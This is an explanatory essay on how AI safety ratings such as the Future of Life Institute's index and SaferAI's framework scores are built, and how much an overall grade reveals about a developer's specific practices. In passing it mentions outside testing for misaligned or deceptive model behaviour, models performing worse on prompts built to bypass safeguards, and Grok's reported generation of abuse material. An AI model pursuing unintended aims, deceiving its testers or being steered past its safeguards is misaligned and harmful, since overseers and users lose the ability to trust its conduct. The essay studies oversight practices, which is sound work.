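# What an overall safety grade reveals about an AI developer's specific safety practices

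## The ratings and the question outsiders bring to them

AI safety ratings are published assessments of how well AI developers manage the dangers of their own systems. Nonprofits, university groups and at least one individual produce them, mainly from documents the developers have released. Most raters condense their findings about a developer into a single overall grade, given as a letter, number or percentage. Regulators, investors, journalists and business customers have little access to the developers, so they often start with the overall grade.

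A hospital purchasing manager choosing a supplier of AI software might see that one company has a C+, the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), and conclude that outside experts must have tested its model before release. She would be right about that company, Anthropic, which gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, unreleased versions of Claude Opus 4.7 to test for hacking ability and signs of misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). But she would be wrong to assume that a company with a low grade had no outside testing. Meta has a D+, and it also brought in outside testers, including Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models. Z.ai, a Chinese developer with a D-, told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no such tests. xAI, with an F, did not specify any in its model's documentation.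 For Alibaba Cloud (D-), DeepSeek (F) and Mistral (F), the raters found no public mention of outside testing, which leaves open whether any took place.

The manager is asking how confident one can be that a company has practice P, given its overall grade G. That confidence is written Pr(P | G), the probability of the practice given the grade. Pr(P) is the estimate a sensible person would hold before seeing any grade. The difference between the two is the grade's diagnostic value, which is how much learning the grade should change one's estimate.

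A person can be very confident about whether a company follows a practice without the grade adding to that confidence. If almost every large developer commissioned outside tests, the manager could safely expect them at a C+ company, but she could do so just as safely without knowing the grade. The same is true of rare practices. The Future of Life Institute looked for companies that have independent experts check the quality of their in-house safety evaluations, and found no mention of this at any of the nine it graded. Someone who knows this should not expect such checks at the C+ company.

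P also needs a more precise definition, because "outside testing" covers different arrangements. At OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the longest continuous access that any outside tester had before release was between two and three weeks. Google DeepMind pays its testers; OpenAI offers payment, which some decline. OpenAI's outside tests finished only after its own staff had begun using the model widely, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not specify when theirs finished. If the manager wants to know whether outsiders finish testing a model before the developer's own staff use it widely, Meta, with its D+, is the only one of the nine documented as meeting that standard. The evidence also concerns particular models. Anthropic released a newer one, Claude Fable 5, in June 2026, and anyone who applies the C+ to that model is assuming that the practice carried over.

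### Practice, commitment and disclosure

A practice is something a developer does. Anthropic's handing over of Opus 4.7 for testing is an example.

A commitment is a public statement of what a developer will do. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, commit to having qualified independent evaluators assess their models for the gravest risks. They are exempt if they have already shown that the model is as safe as one that passed, or if they cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. A company could therefore meet its commitment without commissioning any outside tests.

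A disclosure is what a developer publishes or tells a rater about its practices. Anthropic described the British tests in its system card, the document a developer issues with a model to report how it examined the model. Z.ai's answer that it had commissioned no tests is also a disclosure, and is more informative than DeepSeek's silence. Some laws require only disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report the extent to which third-party evaluators took part in assessing a new model for catastrophic risk, and a developer that used none could presumably comply by saying so.

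Raters examine such matters one item, or indicator, at a time. The Future of Life Institute's index has 37 indicators, including "pre-deployment external safety testing." Related indicators are grouped into a domain, which gets its own grade. Outside testing belongs to the risk assessment domain, along with five other indicators, including the company's in-house tests for dangerous abilities and the rewards it pays to people who find flaws in its models. The remaining domains cover current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that humans might be unable to control), governance and information sharing. A safety framework is a company's published policy for identifying and limiting severe risks from its models, and it consists largely of commitments. Several rounds of averaging separate the overall grade from any single indicator.

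### Four raters

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, especially AI. It issues its index twice a year, and the July 2026 edition is the fourth. Seven outside reviewers, most of them professors, graded nine companies. They relied on system cards, research papers, company policies, news reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai returned. They took no new information into account after 3 June 2026. The reviewers considered testing and whistleblower protection, but also military contracts, positions on AI legislation and what company leaders say in public about extreme risks, so a company can lose marks over matters that a hospital's purchasing manager would not think of as safety.

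Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, which reported the July grades, notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share the concern. Mistral complained to Axios that the institute's approach penalises open-weight models, which customers can download and fit with their own safety controls. The complaint bears on what counts as a practice, since a rating of the developer can easily miss the controls that customers add.

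SaferAI, a France-based nonprofit (Semafor, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025), rates the text of companies' safety frameworks, which is a much narrower subject. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these policies against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped them into four "dimensions", SaferAI's word for domains. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

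SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, drew on all public documents. Stelling and colleagues later used only the frameworks, partly because a system card may record something a company did once, while a framework is a formal commitment to keep doing it, and partly because bigger companies publish more and might score higher for that alone. A SaferAI percentage therefore reflects what Anthropic has promised about outside testing, and the British tests of Opus 4.7 could not have raised it.

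AI Lab Watch is a website run by one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, who scores companies on what they do to avert catastrophic risks. He considers evidence that SaferAI now leaves out, such as safety research and system cards. He last updated the site in September 2025, so it reflects none of the models or policy changes of 2026. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the post announcing the current version, he wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. When a commenter asked why the site then displayed so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing and better than any substitute available at the time.

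Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models of the kind that underlie chatbots. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT published the third and latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), in December 2025. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of transparency, according to the project's site, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). A company could, in principle, score well despite poor practice, because openly reporting that it commissioned no outside tests would still be transparent.

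The average transparency score is low, falling from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), which announced the 2025 scores, described an industry that withholds key information. Some of the drop may come from changes in the assessment. For the 2025 edition, the team added indicators, made several existing ones harder to satisfy and scored four companies for the first time, including DeepSeek and xAI. The 2025 average is therefore better evidence about the industry's transparency than the drop is.

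### The July 2026 grades

These are the overall grades from the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 edition. The scores use the American grade-point scale, where an A+ is 4.3, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0. The second column shows which model the reviewers' evidence on risk assessment covers.

| Company | Model examined | Overall grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | C+ | 2.66 |
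| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen 3.5 Max | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | V4 | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | F | 0.33 |

One sentence in the full report gives OpenAI a C+, which was its grade in the previous edition. The report's tables and the institute's two-page summary both list a C.

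A company's safety grade differs from a model's safety score. To score a model, benchmarks such as AILuminate and Stanford's HELM Safety give it a fixed set of prompts and count how often it responds acceptably. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse on prompts designed to bypass its safeguards. Such scores measure a model's behavior but don't show who tested it before release or what happens to an employee who raises a concern.

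The two kinds of rating overlap, because model benchmarks supply four of the nine indicators in the Future of Life Institute's domain on current harms. But benchmarks do not determine the overall grade. The reviewers thought Alibaba Cloud's benchmark results were stronger than expected, and the company still received a D-. *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, an article in the trade publication eWeek, advised readers to use the grades as a measure of how vendors govern themselves, and warned that they do not certify how safely a given model performs in production. That is sound advice for the hospital, but vendor governance itself includes many separate practices.

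### Why outsiders rely on the summary

The manager could skip the grade and look up outside testing directly, since the Future of Life Institute publishes the evidence it gave its reviewers, but this would take her some time. The full report runs to more than 120 pages, and the entry on outside testing alone is a nine-column table that covers two pages. Anthropic's part of that table draws on six pages of a long system card and on the company's answers to seven survey questions. SaferAI's material is even longer: Stelling and colleagues explain 780 separate scores in over 100,000 words. The Future of Life Institute also offers the two-page summary, which it says is meant to help policymakers and the public tell genuine safety measures from empty commitments. A buyer who tries to infer a specific practice from the letter grade is therefore doing roughly what the institute hopes.

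Reading everything would not always give her an answer, either. Companies choose most of what they disclose, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify their claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Outsiders cannot see some practices at all. The institute gives the example of spending on security for model weights, the trained numerical values a thief would need to copy a model. It does not try to assess this spending because companies rarely publish anything about it. An outsider who wants to know about weight security may well fall back on the overall grade, but the reviewers who set that grade could not see the practice either.

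## How the overall grades are calculated

The reviewers on the Future of Life Institute's panel read the evidence on all the indicators in a domain and gave each company one letter grade for that domain. They did not grade individual indicators, such as outside testing or whistleblower protection. The overall grade is an average of the domain grades. To learn about one practice from a C+, a purchasing manager would therefore have to work backwards through the average and then through expert judgements that the institute keeps confidential.

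### From 37 indicators to one letter

The institute's staff first choose the indicators and the companies. For the July 2026 edition, they kept 35 indicators from the December edition and added two, on major safety incidents and military use. They chose companies mainly for having models near the top of Arena, a public leaderboard. They also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, which is presumably why they included Mistral.

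Next they gather evidence and arrange it in grading sheets. For each indicator, a sheet gives a definition, the reason for including it, any relevant laws and a set of facts about each company, with survey answers marked as such.

The seven reviewers received the sheets on 3 June, and each graded only the domains in their area of expertise. The sheets define each letter grade by a standard of performance, so in principle every company could earn an A, and a C does not mean average for the industry. The institute did not tell reviewers how much weight to give each indicator. A reviewer grading risk assessment could treat outside testing as decisive or barely count it, with or without a short comment explaining the choice.

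The rest is arithmetic with the grade-point values of the letters. If *n* reviewers graded a company in some domain, and g₁ to gₙ are the values of their grades, the domain score D is:

D = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

The overall score S is the average of the six domain scores:

S = (D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + D₅ + D₆) / 6

If four reviewers give a company a B, a B-, a C+ and a C for governance, those grades convert to 3.0, 2.7, 2.3 and 2.0, and the domain score is their average, 2.5. Governance contributes a sixth of that, about 0.42, to the overall score. The institute then converts the overall score back into a letter.

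Every domain counts for a sixth of the score, whether it has four indicators or ten, so an indicator in a small domain is likely to matter more than one in a large domain. The last column below shows how much each indicator would count if reviewers weighted all the indicators within a domain equally.

| Domain | Indicators | Share of overall score per indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | 2.8% |
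| Current harms | 9 | 1.9% |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | 4.2% |
| Existential safety | 4 | 4.2% |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | 4.2% |
| Information sharing | 10 | 1.7% |

On this assumption, a company that improved from an F to an A+ on outside testing alone would gain about 0.12 points overall. Neighbouring letter grades are mostly 0.3 or 0.4 points apart, so its overall grade would probably stay the same. Whistleblowing would count for much more, because it makes up three of the four governance indicators and therefore an eighth of the overall score. These figures are only illustrative, since each reviewer weighted the indicators by their own judgement.

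Reviewers also have unequal influence. Each one controls 5.6% of a company's overall score in a domain with three reviewers, but 2.4% in a domain with seven.

### SaferAI's fixed weights

Stelling and colleagues, who produced SaferAI's ratings, built the overall grades up from 65 criteria, each with a checklist. One criterion is whether a framework defines the most risk the company is willing to accept, for example as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. A framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. The steps are smaller at the ends of the scale because the researchers thought it took more precision to distinguish silence from a bare mention than to make distinctions in the middle. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

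At SaferAI, one researcher first scored three of the four dimensions, and another scored the fourth, risk governance. Two more checked all the scores for consistency, and the team revised them until little disagreement remained. SaferAI's researchers therefore settle most of their differences before they calculate the overall grade, whereas the Future of Life Institute averages its reviewers' differing scores.

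Each criterion has a fixed weight within its dimension, and the overall score is the average of the four dimension scores. Anthropic's framework scored 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing and evaluating them, 41% for treating them (the safeguards) and 49% for governance, giving an overall score of 34%. Readers can only roughly reproduce the overall scores in the Future of Life Institute's index, because the institute publishes domain results as letters, which leave out decimals that went into the score. The values of Anthropic's six letters average 2.55, but its published score is 2.66.

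The institute modelled the four indicators in its safety frameworks domain on SaferAI's four dimensions and used some of SaferAI's evidence, but had its own reviewers do the grading. A SaferAI percentage is based entirely on a developer's safety framework, while that domain makes up one sixth of the institute's grade.

SaferAI's researchers weighted each criterion by how important they thought it was, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage deserves a score of 25% or 50%. But they applied the same weights to all twelve companies and published their reasons for every score. Those reasons are especially useful in the case of G42, an Emirati company whose framework came third, because SaferAI helped to write that framework. A sceptical reader can look up the passages behind each of G42's scores.

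Letting reviewers set the weights helps when a formula would handle some evidence badly. Meta's written whistleblowing policy looked reasonable, but the panel marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that stops someone from criticising it. With fixed weights, the policy would still have kept its set share of the marks.

The drawback is that reviewers may not treat companies alike. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all dropped earlier bans on military uses of their models, but reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, according to the institute's report. The same indicator may have lowered Anthropic's grade but not OpenAI's. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts choose their own weights and keeping the grades consistent.

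SaferAI's method also helpfully lets a reader who cares about one practice ignore the total and look at the score for the relevant criterion. She should still check the reasons for that score, because where companies can reach the same goal in different ways, SaferAI sometimes counts only the better of two alternatives. For example, a framework that commits the company to thorough outside evaluation can earn full marks without a strong commitment to in-house evaluation. A reader who saw only the full marks would not know which of the two the company had promised.

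### Strong domains make up for weak ones

Both raters take averages, so a good result in one area can offset a poor one in another. Three Bs and three Ds average (3 × 3.0 + 3 × 1.0) / 6 = 2.0, which is a C, the same as six Cs. Four As and two Fs average 2.67, a hundredth of a point above Anthropic's July score, and would earn the same C+. Anthropic failed no domain, but readers can't tell that from its overall grade alone.

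xAI and NVIDIA are a real example from SaferAI's results. Both scored 16% overall. xAI's framework scored higher for identifying risks (22% against 14%), but NVIDIA's scored higher for safeguards (14% against 5%) and for governance. Neither framework is strong, but a customer concerned mainly with safeguards has a reason to prefer NVIDIA's, and could not learn this from the overall scores.

Very low averages are more informative because they limit how high any single domain score can be. Mistral's score of 0.33 means that its six domain scores add up to about 2, so it cannot have done better than about a C in any of them.

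A rater could instead require a minimum grade in every domain. For example, it might give an overall C only to companies with at least a C- in every domain. Under that rule, none of the nine companies would have earned a C in July, because the highest grade for existential safety was a D+. In the strictest version, the overall grade is the lowest domain grade. Anthropic and OpenAI would then have a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six an F.

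Under a strict minimum rule, an overall C would guarantee at least a C in every domain, which an average does not. But the rule would also discard information. Meta and Mistral would get the same grade, although Meta's average is four times as high, and the reviewers who graded existential safety would in effect have decided every company's overall grade.

The choice between an average and a minimum depends on whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Good whistleblower protection might partly make up for weak auditing, since both help to bring problems to light. But publishing a chatbot's standing instructions, which counts towards information sharing, does not make up for inadequate testing of the model. An average suits an investor who wants a general sense of a company's effort, while a hospital that cannot accept a gap in testing would be better off with a minimum.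 That minimum would have to apply to testing itself, because strengths can also offset weaknesses within a domain. For example, a reviewer can give a company a C for risk assessment despite a lack of outside testing if its in-house work is good enough.

### Where one letter ends and the next begins

The Future of Life Institute rounds down when it converts scores to letters. Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ because a B- requires 2.7, and xAI's 0.65 is an F because a D- requires 0.7. If the institute rounded to the nearest letter instead, six of the nine companies would move up a step: Anthropic to a B-, OpenAI to a C+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud to a D, and xAI and DeepSeek to a D-. Mistral would then be the only company with an F, instead of one of three.

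A small change in a company's score can change its letter grade. OpenAI scored 2.31 in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition, just above the 2.3 needed for a C+. In July it scored 2.28 and received a C, and the institute put a downward arrow next to its earlier grade. Google DeepMind's score fell by 0.07 and Alibaba Cloud's by 0.11, both more than OpenAI's 0.03, but neither company crossed a grade boundary or got an arrow.

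A fall of 0.03 could easily come from the grading. Even if all seven reviewers had graded OpenAI in all six domains, raising about three of the 42 grades by one step would have brought the company back to a C+. The list of indicators and some members of the panel had also changed since December. The drop from C+ to C would therefore give a customer little reason to think that OpenAI had become less careful.

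The sentence in the July report that still lists OpenAI's grade as a C+ is probably left over from December. Rounding to the nearest letter grade wouldn't explain it, because the same sentence also lists Anthropic's 2.66 as a C+, and rounding would make that a B-.

F is the least precise grade, covering every score from 0 to just under 0.7, about twice the range of most other letters. This helps explain why Z.ai ranks above Alibaba Cloud in the July table, with 0.88 against 0.87, even though Alibaba Cloud's letters match Z.ai's in five domains and its letter is higher in the sixth. Z.ai must have scored higher within some of the letters they shared. This is hard to work out from the Future of Life Institute's web page, which lists values only for whole letters, not for pluses and minuses.

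SaferAI publishes percentages, so it has no such boundaries, but a percentage can look more exact than it is. Anthropic scores 34% and OpenAI 33%. If all 65 criteria counted equally, raising OpenAI's score from 25% to 50% on three of them would close the gap.

### One yardstick for different companies

Comparing companies by overall grade is fair only if the indicators suit all of them. Mistral, which the Future of Life Institute graded for the first time in July and ranked last, disputes that they do. Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA* reports that Mistral told AFP the institute had designed its criteria for closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. Mistral also said that it complies with the EU's AI Act. It told Axios that its customers can add controls, and that open models, which outsiders can examine, are a check on the power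 of a few companies.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, replied that he had expected more from a European company. In AFP's English report, carried by NDTV, he added that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" and that the company had not answered the survey. This may explain why the reviewers had so little information, but it does not settle whether the criteria suit open models. A company that declines the survey can also lose marks twice, because taking part is itself one of the ten indicators for information sharing.

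Parts of the index favour closed models. One indicator treats releasing a model's weights as a risk, because users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The survey also covers whether a company can return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide, which no developer can do once customers have their own copies. However, the privacy indicator gives credit for letting customers run a powerful model on their own machines, where the developer never sees their data.

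The indicator on removing safeguards cannot explain Mistral's last place. It is one of nine indicators in its domain, so with equal weights it makes up about 1.9% of the overall score. Even if Mistral had received zero for this indicator, changing that to an A+ would have raised its overall score only from 0.33 to 0.41, still the lowest of the nine developers.

Other shortcomings at Mistral have little to do with open weights. The company promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish a safety framework and, as Stelling and colleagues noted, had not done so. On AIR-Bench, a test of whether models refuse requests that break laws or company policies, Mistral's model scored 0.40 out of 1, the lowest of the eight tested. Z.ai, which also releases the weights of its leading model, scored 0.94, the highest. The test ignores the controls that customers add, but this applies to Z.ai's model as well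 as Mistral's.

The top four companies in the overall ranking are all American and all keep the weights of their leading models private. In *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, Krishan (2026) asked Tegmark and Sabina Nong, who led the evidence collection, about this pattern. Both warned against reading it as a contest between closed and open models, since xAI, a closed developer, ranks next to DeepSeek, an open one. Tegmark said he did not know whether the top three do well because they are American or because they are the richest and have been at it longest. Nine companies are too few to separate these explanations.

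The institute makes some allowance for companies that work under different laws. American developers often publish voluntary commitments, while Chinese developers publish few, possibly because they deal with their regulators in other ways. Chinese developers are more likely to face draft laws and official standards that have not yet taken effect. The institute says it is not obvious whether companies are more likely to follow voluntary commitments or these drafts and standards. It therefore gives reviewers an account of the relevant Chinese rules in each domain, from binding laws to policy speeches, and lists provisions from the EU's Code of Practice and from laws in California, New York and Illinois.

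The legal material does not enter the formula. The institute offers it as background and leaves each reviewer to decide how much credit a company deserves for a practice that its government requires, so this adjustment is as hard to trace as the rest of the weighting. The report does comment that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety.

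For some practices, a legal requirement is better evidence of what a developer does than its overall grade. All three Chinese developers receive credit on the watermarking grading sheet for labelling AI-generated text, because a national standard requires it. The standard doesn't guarantee compliance, and Chinese authorities have taken action against companies that violated it. But it is still a better indication of whether Alibaba Cloud labels such text than the company's overall grade of D-.

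## How much a grade says about a single practice

A grade is evidence of a practice only if companies that follow the practice get that grade more often than companies that don't. If companies with and without outside testing got a C+ equally often, the hospital's purchasing manager would learn nothing about outside testing from a C+. If the rates differ, she can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much the grade should change her estimate of the probability that a company uses outside testing.

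### Revising an estimate

With P for the practice and G for the grade, the rule is:

Pr(P | G) = Pr(G | P) × Pr(P) / [Pr(G | P) × Pr(P) + Pr(G | not P) × Pr(not P)]

Pr(G | P) is the chance that a company with the practice gets the grade, and Pr(G | not P) is the chance that a company without it does. Dividing Pr(G | P) by Pr(G | not P) gives the likelihood ratio, L, which measures the strength of the evidence. A ratio of 1 means that the grade is no evidence either way. The rule is easier to use with odds:

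odds of P after seeing G = L × odds of P before seeing G

In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, 40 have outsiders test their models before release. Of those 40, 30 earn a C or better, as do 15 of the other 60, so L = 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. A grade of C or better therefore raises the odds that a developer uses outside testers from 40 to 60 to 120 to 60, a probability of 67%. Counting gives the same answer, since 45 developers have a C or better and 30 of them use outside testers. For a developer with a grade below C, the estimate drops from 40% to 18% (10 out of 55).

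The same likelihood ratio can change an estimate a lot or hardly at all, depending on how common the practice is. With L = 3, an estimate of 40% rises to 67%, but an estimate of 5% rises only to 14%, and one of 95% only to 98%.

For a real grade, part of L comes from arithmetic, because the practice itself counts towards the grade. With equal weights within each domain, outside testing is worth at most about 0.12 points overall. If it were unrelated to anything else a company does, and overall scores followed a bell curve with the average and spread of the nine July scores (1.27 and 0.85), about 22% of companies with top marks for outside testing would reach a C overall, compared with 18% of those with an F for it. L would then be about 1.2, enough to raise an estimate from 50% to 55%. The same calculation gives an L of about 2.5 for the three whistleblowing indicators together, which count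 for much more.

So if a C+ is strong evidence of outside testing, the main reason must be that companies with outside testing also tend to do other things that raise their grades.

### What the overall grade leaves out

A reader who has the domain scores can calculate the overall grade from them, and therefore knows everything that a reader of the overall grade knows. The reverse isn't true. Information theorists call the general result the data-processing inequality. If G is calculated from a set of scores X and nothing else, then

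I(P; G) ≤ I(P; X)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. An averaging formula can preserve what the scores reveal about a practice or lose some of it, but it can't add anything. It usually loses a great deal. Six letters on a thirteen-step scale can form about 4.8 million different report cards, and the overall grade sorts them all into thirteen groups.

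Reviewers may know things about a company that are not in the grading sheets, so a domain grade could contain information that the published evidence lacks, but averaging the grades afterwards can't add any more.

These are the domain grades from the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 edition:

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
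|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

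The overall grade is a good guide to which companies lead, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are ahead of the other six in every domain. It is a poorer guide to a company's grade in a particular domain. Anthropic's domain grades run from D+ to B+, and only its risk assessment grade matches its overall C+. Among the other six companies, the order changes from domain to domain. Meta ranks fourth overall but is behind Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud on current harms, while xAI is ahead of both on risk assessment and safety frameworks.

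### From domains to single practices

Inferring a single practice from an overall grade is harder. The table below shows how many of the nine companies follow each of five practices, according to the Future of Life Institute's evidence. Human uplift trials are controlled experiments that compare how well people can carry out a harmful task with and without a model's help. System prompts are the standing instructions that a developer gives its chatbot.

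| Practice | All nine | D+ or above | D- or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | 5 of 9 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| Disclosed outside testing before release | 4 of 9 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 5 |
| Published whistleblowing policy | 2 of 9 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 5 |
| Published system prompts | 2 of 9 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| Human uplift trials on the model examined | 0 of 9 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 5 |

The overall grade is quite informative about whether a company had published a safety framework. Five of the nine companies had published one, so the chance that a company picked at random had done so was 56%. Among companies graded D+ or better, it was 100%, and among those graded lower, it was 20%. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If five frameworks were distributed at random among nine companies, the four graded D+ or better would all have one only about 4% of the time.

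Four companies are too few to justify 100% certainty, however. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for small samples, adds one imaginary company with the practice and one without it to each group. This changes the estimates to 83% and 29%. The dividing line also makes the grade look more informative than it is, because D+ happens to be where the unbroken run of published frameworks stops.

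xAI is the exception among the lower five. It has a published framework but an overall grade of F, which is lower than the D- given to Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, neither of which has a framework. A customer who wanted a published framework to read and used the overall grades to choose between xAI and Alibaba Cloud would pick the wrong company.

The reversal comes from other domains. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C- for current harms, helped in Alibaba Cloud's case by strong benchmark results. xAI got an F in that domain, and reviewers criticised it for the reported mass generation of child sexual abuse material with its chatbot, Grok. Going by the letter grades, that difference is worth 0.28 points overall, while xAI's advantage on safety frameworks, a D against a D-, is worth 0.05. xAI's overall grade fell from a D in December to an F, although it had not changed its framework since August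 2025.

The domain grade would have been enough to tell which companies have published a framework. The five that have published one all got a D or better for safety frameworks, and the other four got a D- or an F. The data-processing inequality would lead one to expect this, although checking whether the document exists is more direct than relying on even the domain grade.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have an overall grade of C, but only OpenAI has published its whistleblowing policy. Anthropic is the only other company to have published one. Knowing that a company has a C or better therefore raises the probability that it has published a policy from two in nine to two in three. Low grades are more informative here, since none of the six companies below C has published a policy.

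How much a grade reveals about a practice depends on how the practice is worded. The overall grade is nearly useless for telling whether a company says it has any whistleblowing policy at all. Google DeepMind gave the institute details of its unpublished policy in the survey. Meta has a policy that is available only to the people it covers, and Mistral, which received an F, states on its website that it has a formal one.

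The overall grade is no better a guide to what the whistleblowing policies contain. The Future of Life Institute scored each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 features, giving 0 where it found no information. Google DeepMind's unpublished policy averaged 5.6, slightly more than OpenAI's published one at 5.4 and slightly less than Anthropic's at 5.7. Only Anthropic got full marks for letting investigators and an anonymous employee exchange messages. Only OpenAI got any marks for acknowledging a report within seven days, and only Meta got any for training staff in how the system works. The institute found a separate channel for complaints about senior executives at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none at Anthropic, which had a higher overall grade.

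None of the nine companies reported a human uplift trial on the models that the institute examined, so the grade doesn't help predict whether a company ran one on those models. But Anthropic ran such trials on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and an outside laboratory included Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in a trial that tested whether chatbots help novices with laboratory work relevant to biological weapons. If the manager asked about any recent model instead of the current one, a high grade would be some evidence of a trial.

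Of these practices, publishing system prompts matches overall safety grades least closely. Anthropic and xAI publish theirs, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta do not. xAI began doing so in 2025 after two unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions, one of which led the chatbot to make racially charged statements. xAI seems to publish its prompts more because of those incidents than because of its general approach to safety.

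All four companies with a D+ or better disclosed outside testing and none of the others did, a pattern that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The manager can therefore be fairly confident that a company with a C+ has had outside testing, but less confident that a company with an F has not, since most of the lower-graded companies published nothing about it.

### The argument that good practices come together

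The best argument for inferring practices from grades is that safety practices have common causes. One is resources. A company that employs enough specialists to test its models for dangerous abilities also has people who can prepare a model for outside testers and write a safety framework. Once it has lawyers and compliance staff, publishing a whistleblowing policy takes little extra work. Another is safety culture. Leaders who will delay a release because of a worrying test result are probably also willing to listen to employees who raise concerns.

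If a company's general seriousness about safety shapes its individual practices, averaging is an advantage. Each indicator is an imperfect sign of that seriousness, and its errors partly cancel out when a rater combines it with 36 others. The overall grade could then measure seriousness better than any single indicator does. It could even help readers judge practices that raters can't see, such as spending on the security of model weights.

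Two facts from the July edition fit this account. The three companies that lead in every domain are also the only ones of the nine that have submitted detailed safety reports under the G7's Hiroshima process, a voluntary reporting scheme. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only two companies that have published their whistleblowing policies, and also the only two that have published a detailed specification of how their models should behave.

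But disclosure could produce the same pattern. A company that publishes little will do badly on many indicators, whatever it does in private, because raters have little to credit. None of the four companies that failed to return the Future of Life Institute's survey has an overall grade above D-. Reviewers who graded several domains may also have carried a good or bad impression from one to the next. And the institute acknowledges that its method may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to measure, so the grade captures one of the supposed common causes poorly.

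### A test on twelve safety frameworks

SaferAI's scores allow a cleaner test, because all twelve companies in its study have published the document it rates. The scores measure commitments, so the test is whether companies that make strong commitments in one area also make them in others.

| Company | Identifying risks | Governance | Analysing and evaluating risks | Treating risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
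| Anthropic | 26% | 49% | 21% | 41% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 35% | 28% | 38% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 38% | 18% | 24% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 15% | 27% | 20% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 12% | 21% | 27% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 25% | 13% | 28% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 21% | 16% | 23% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 16% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 10% | 14% | 8% | 11% |
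| Naver | 7% | 18% | 7% | 8% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 8% |

Risk identification and governance are useful to compare because they involve different work. Identification means finding out what could go wrong, and governance means deciding who is responsible for dealing with it. Different researchers also did the initial scoring for each, so one person's leniency is less likely to have pushed both scores up.

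The correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It ranges from -1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship. If x and y are a company's scores for identification and governance, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, then:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²] = 540.7 / √(760.7 × 1732.9) = 0.47

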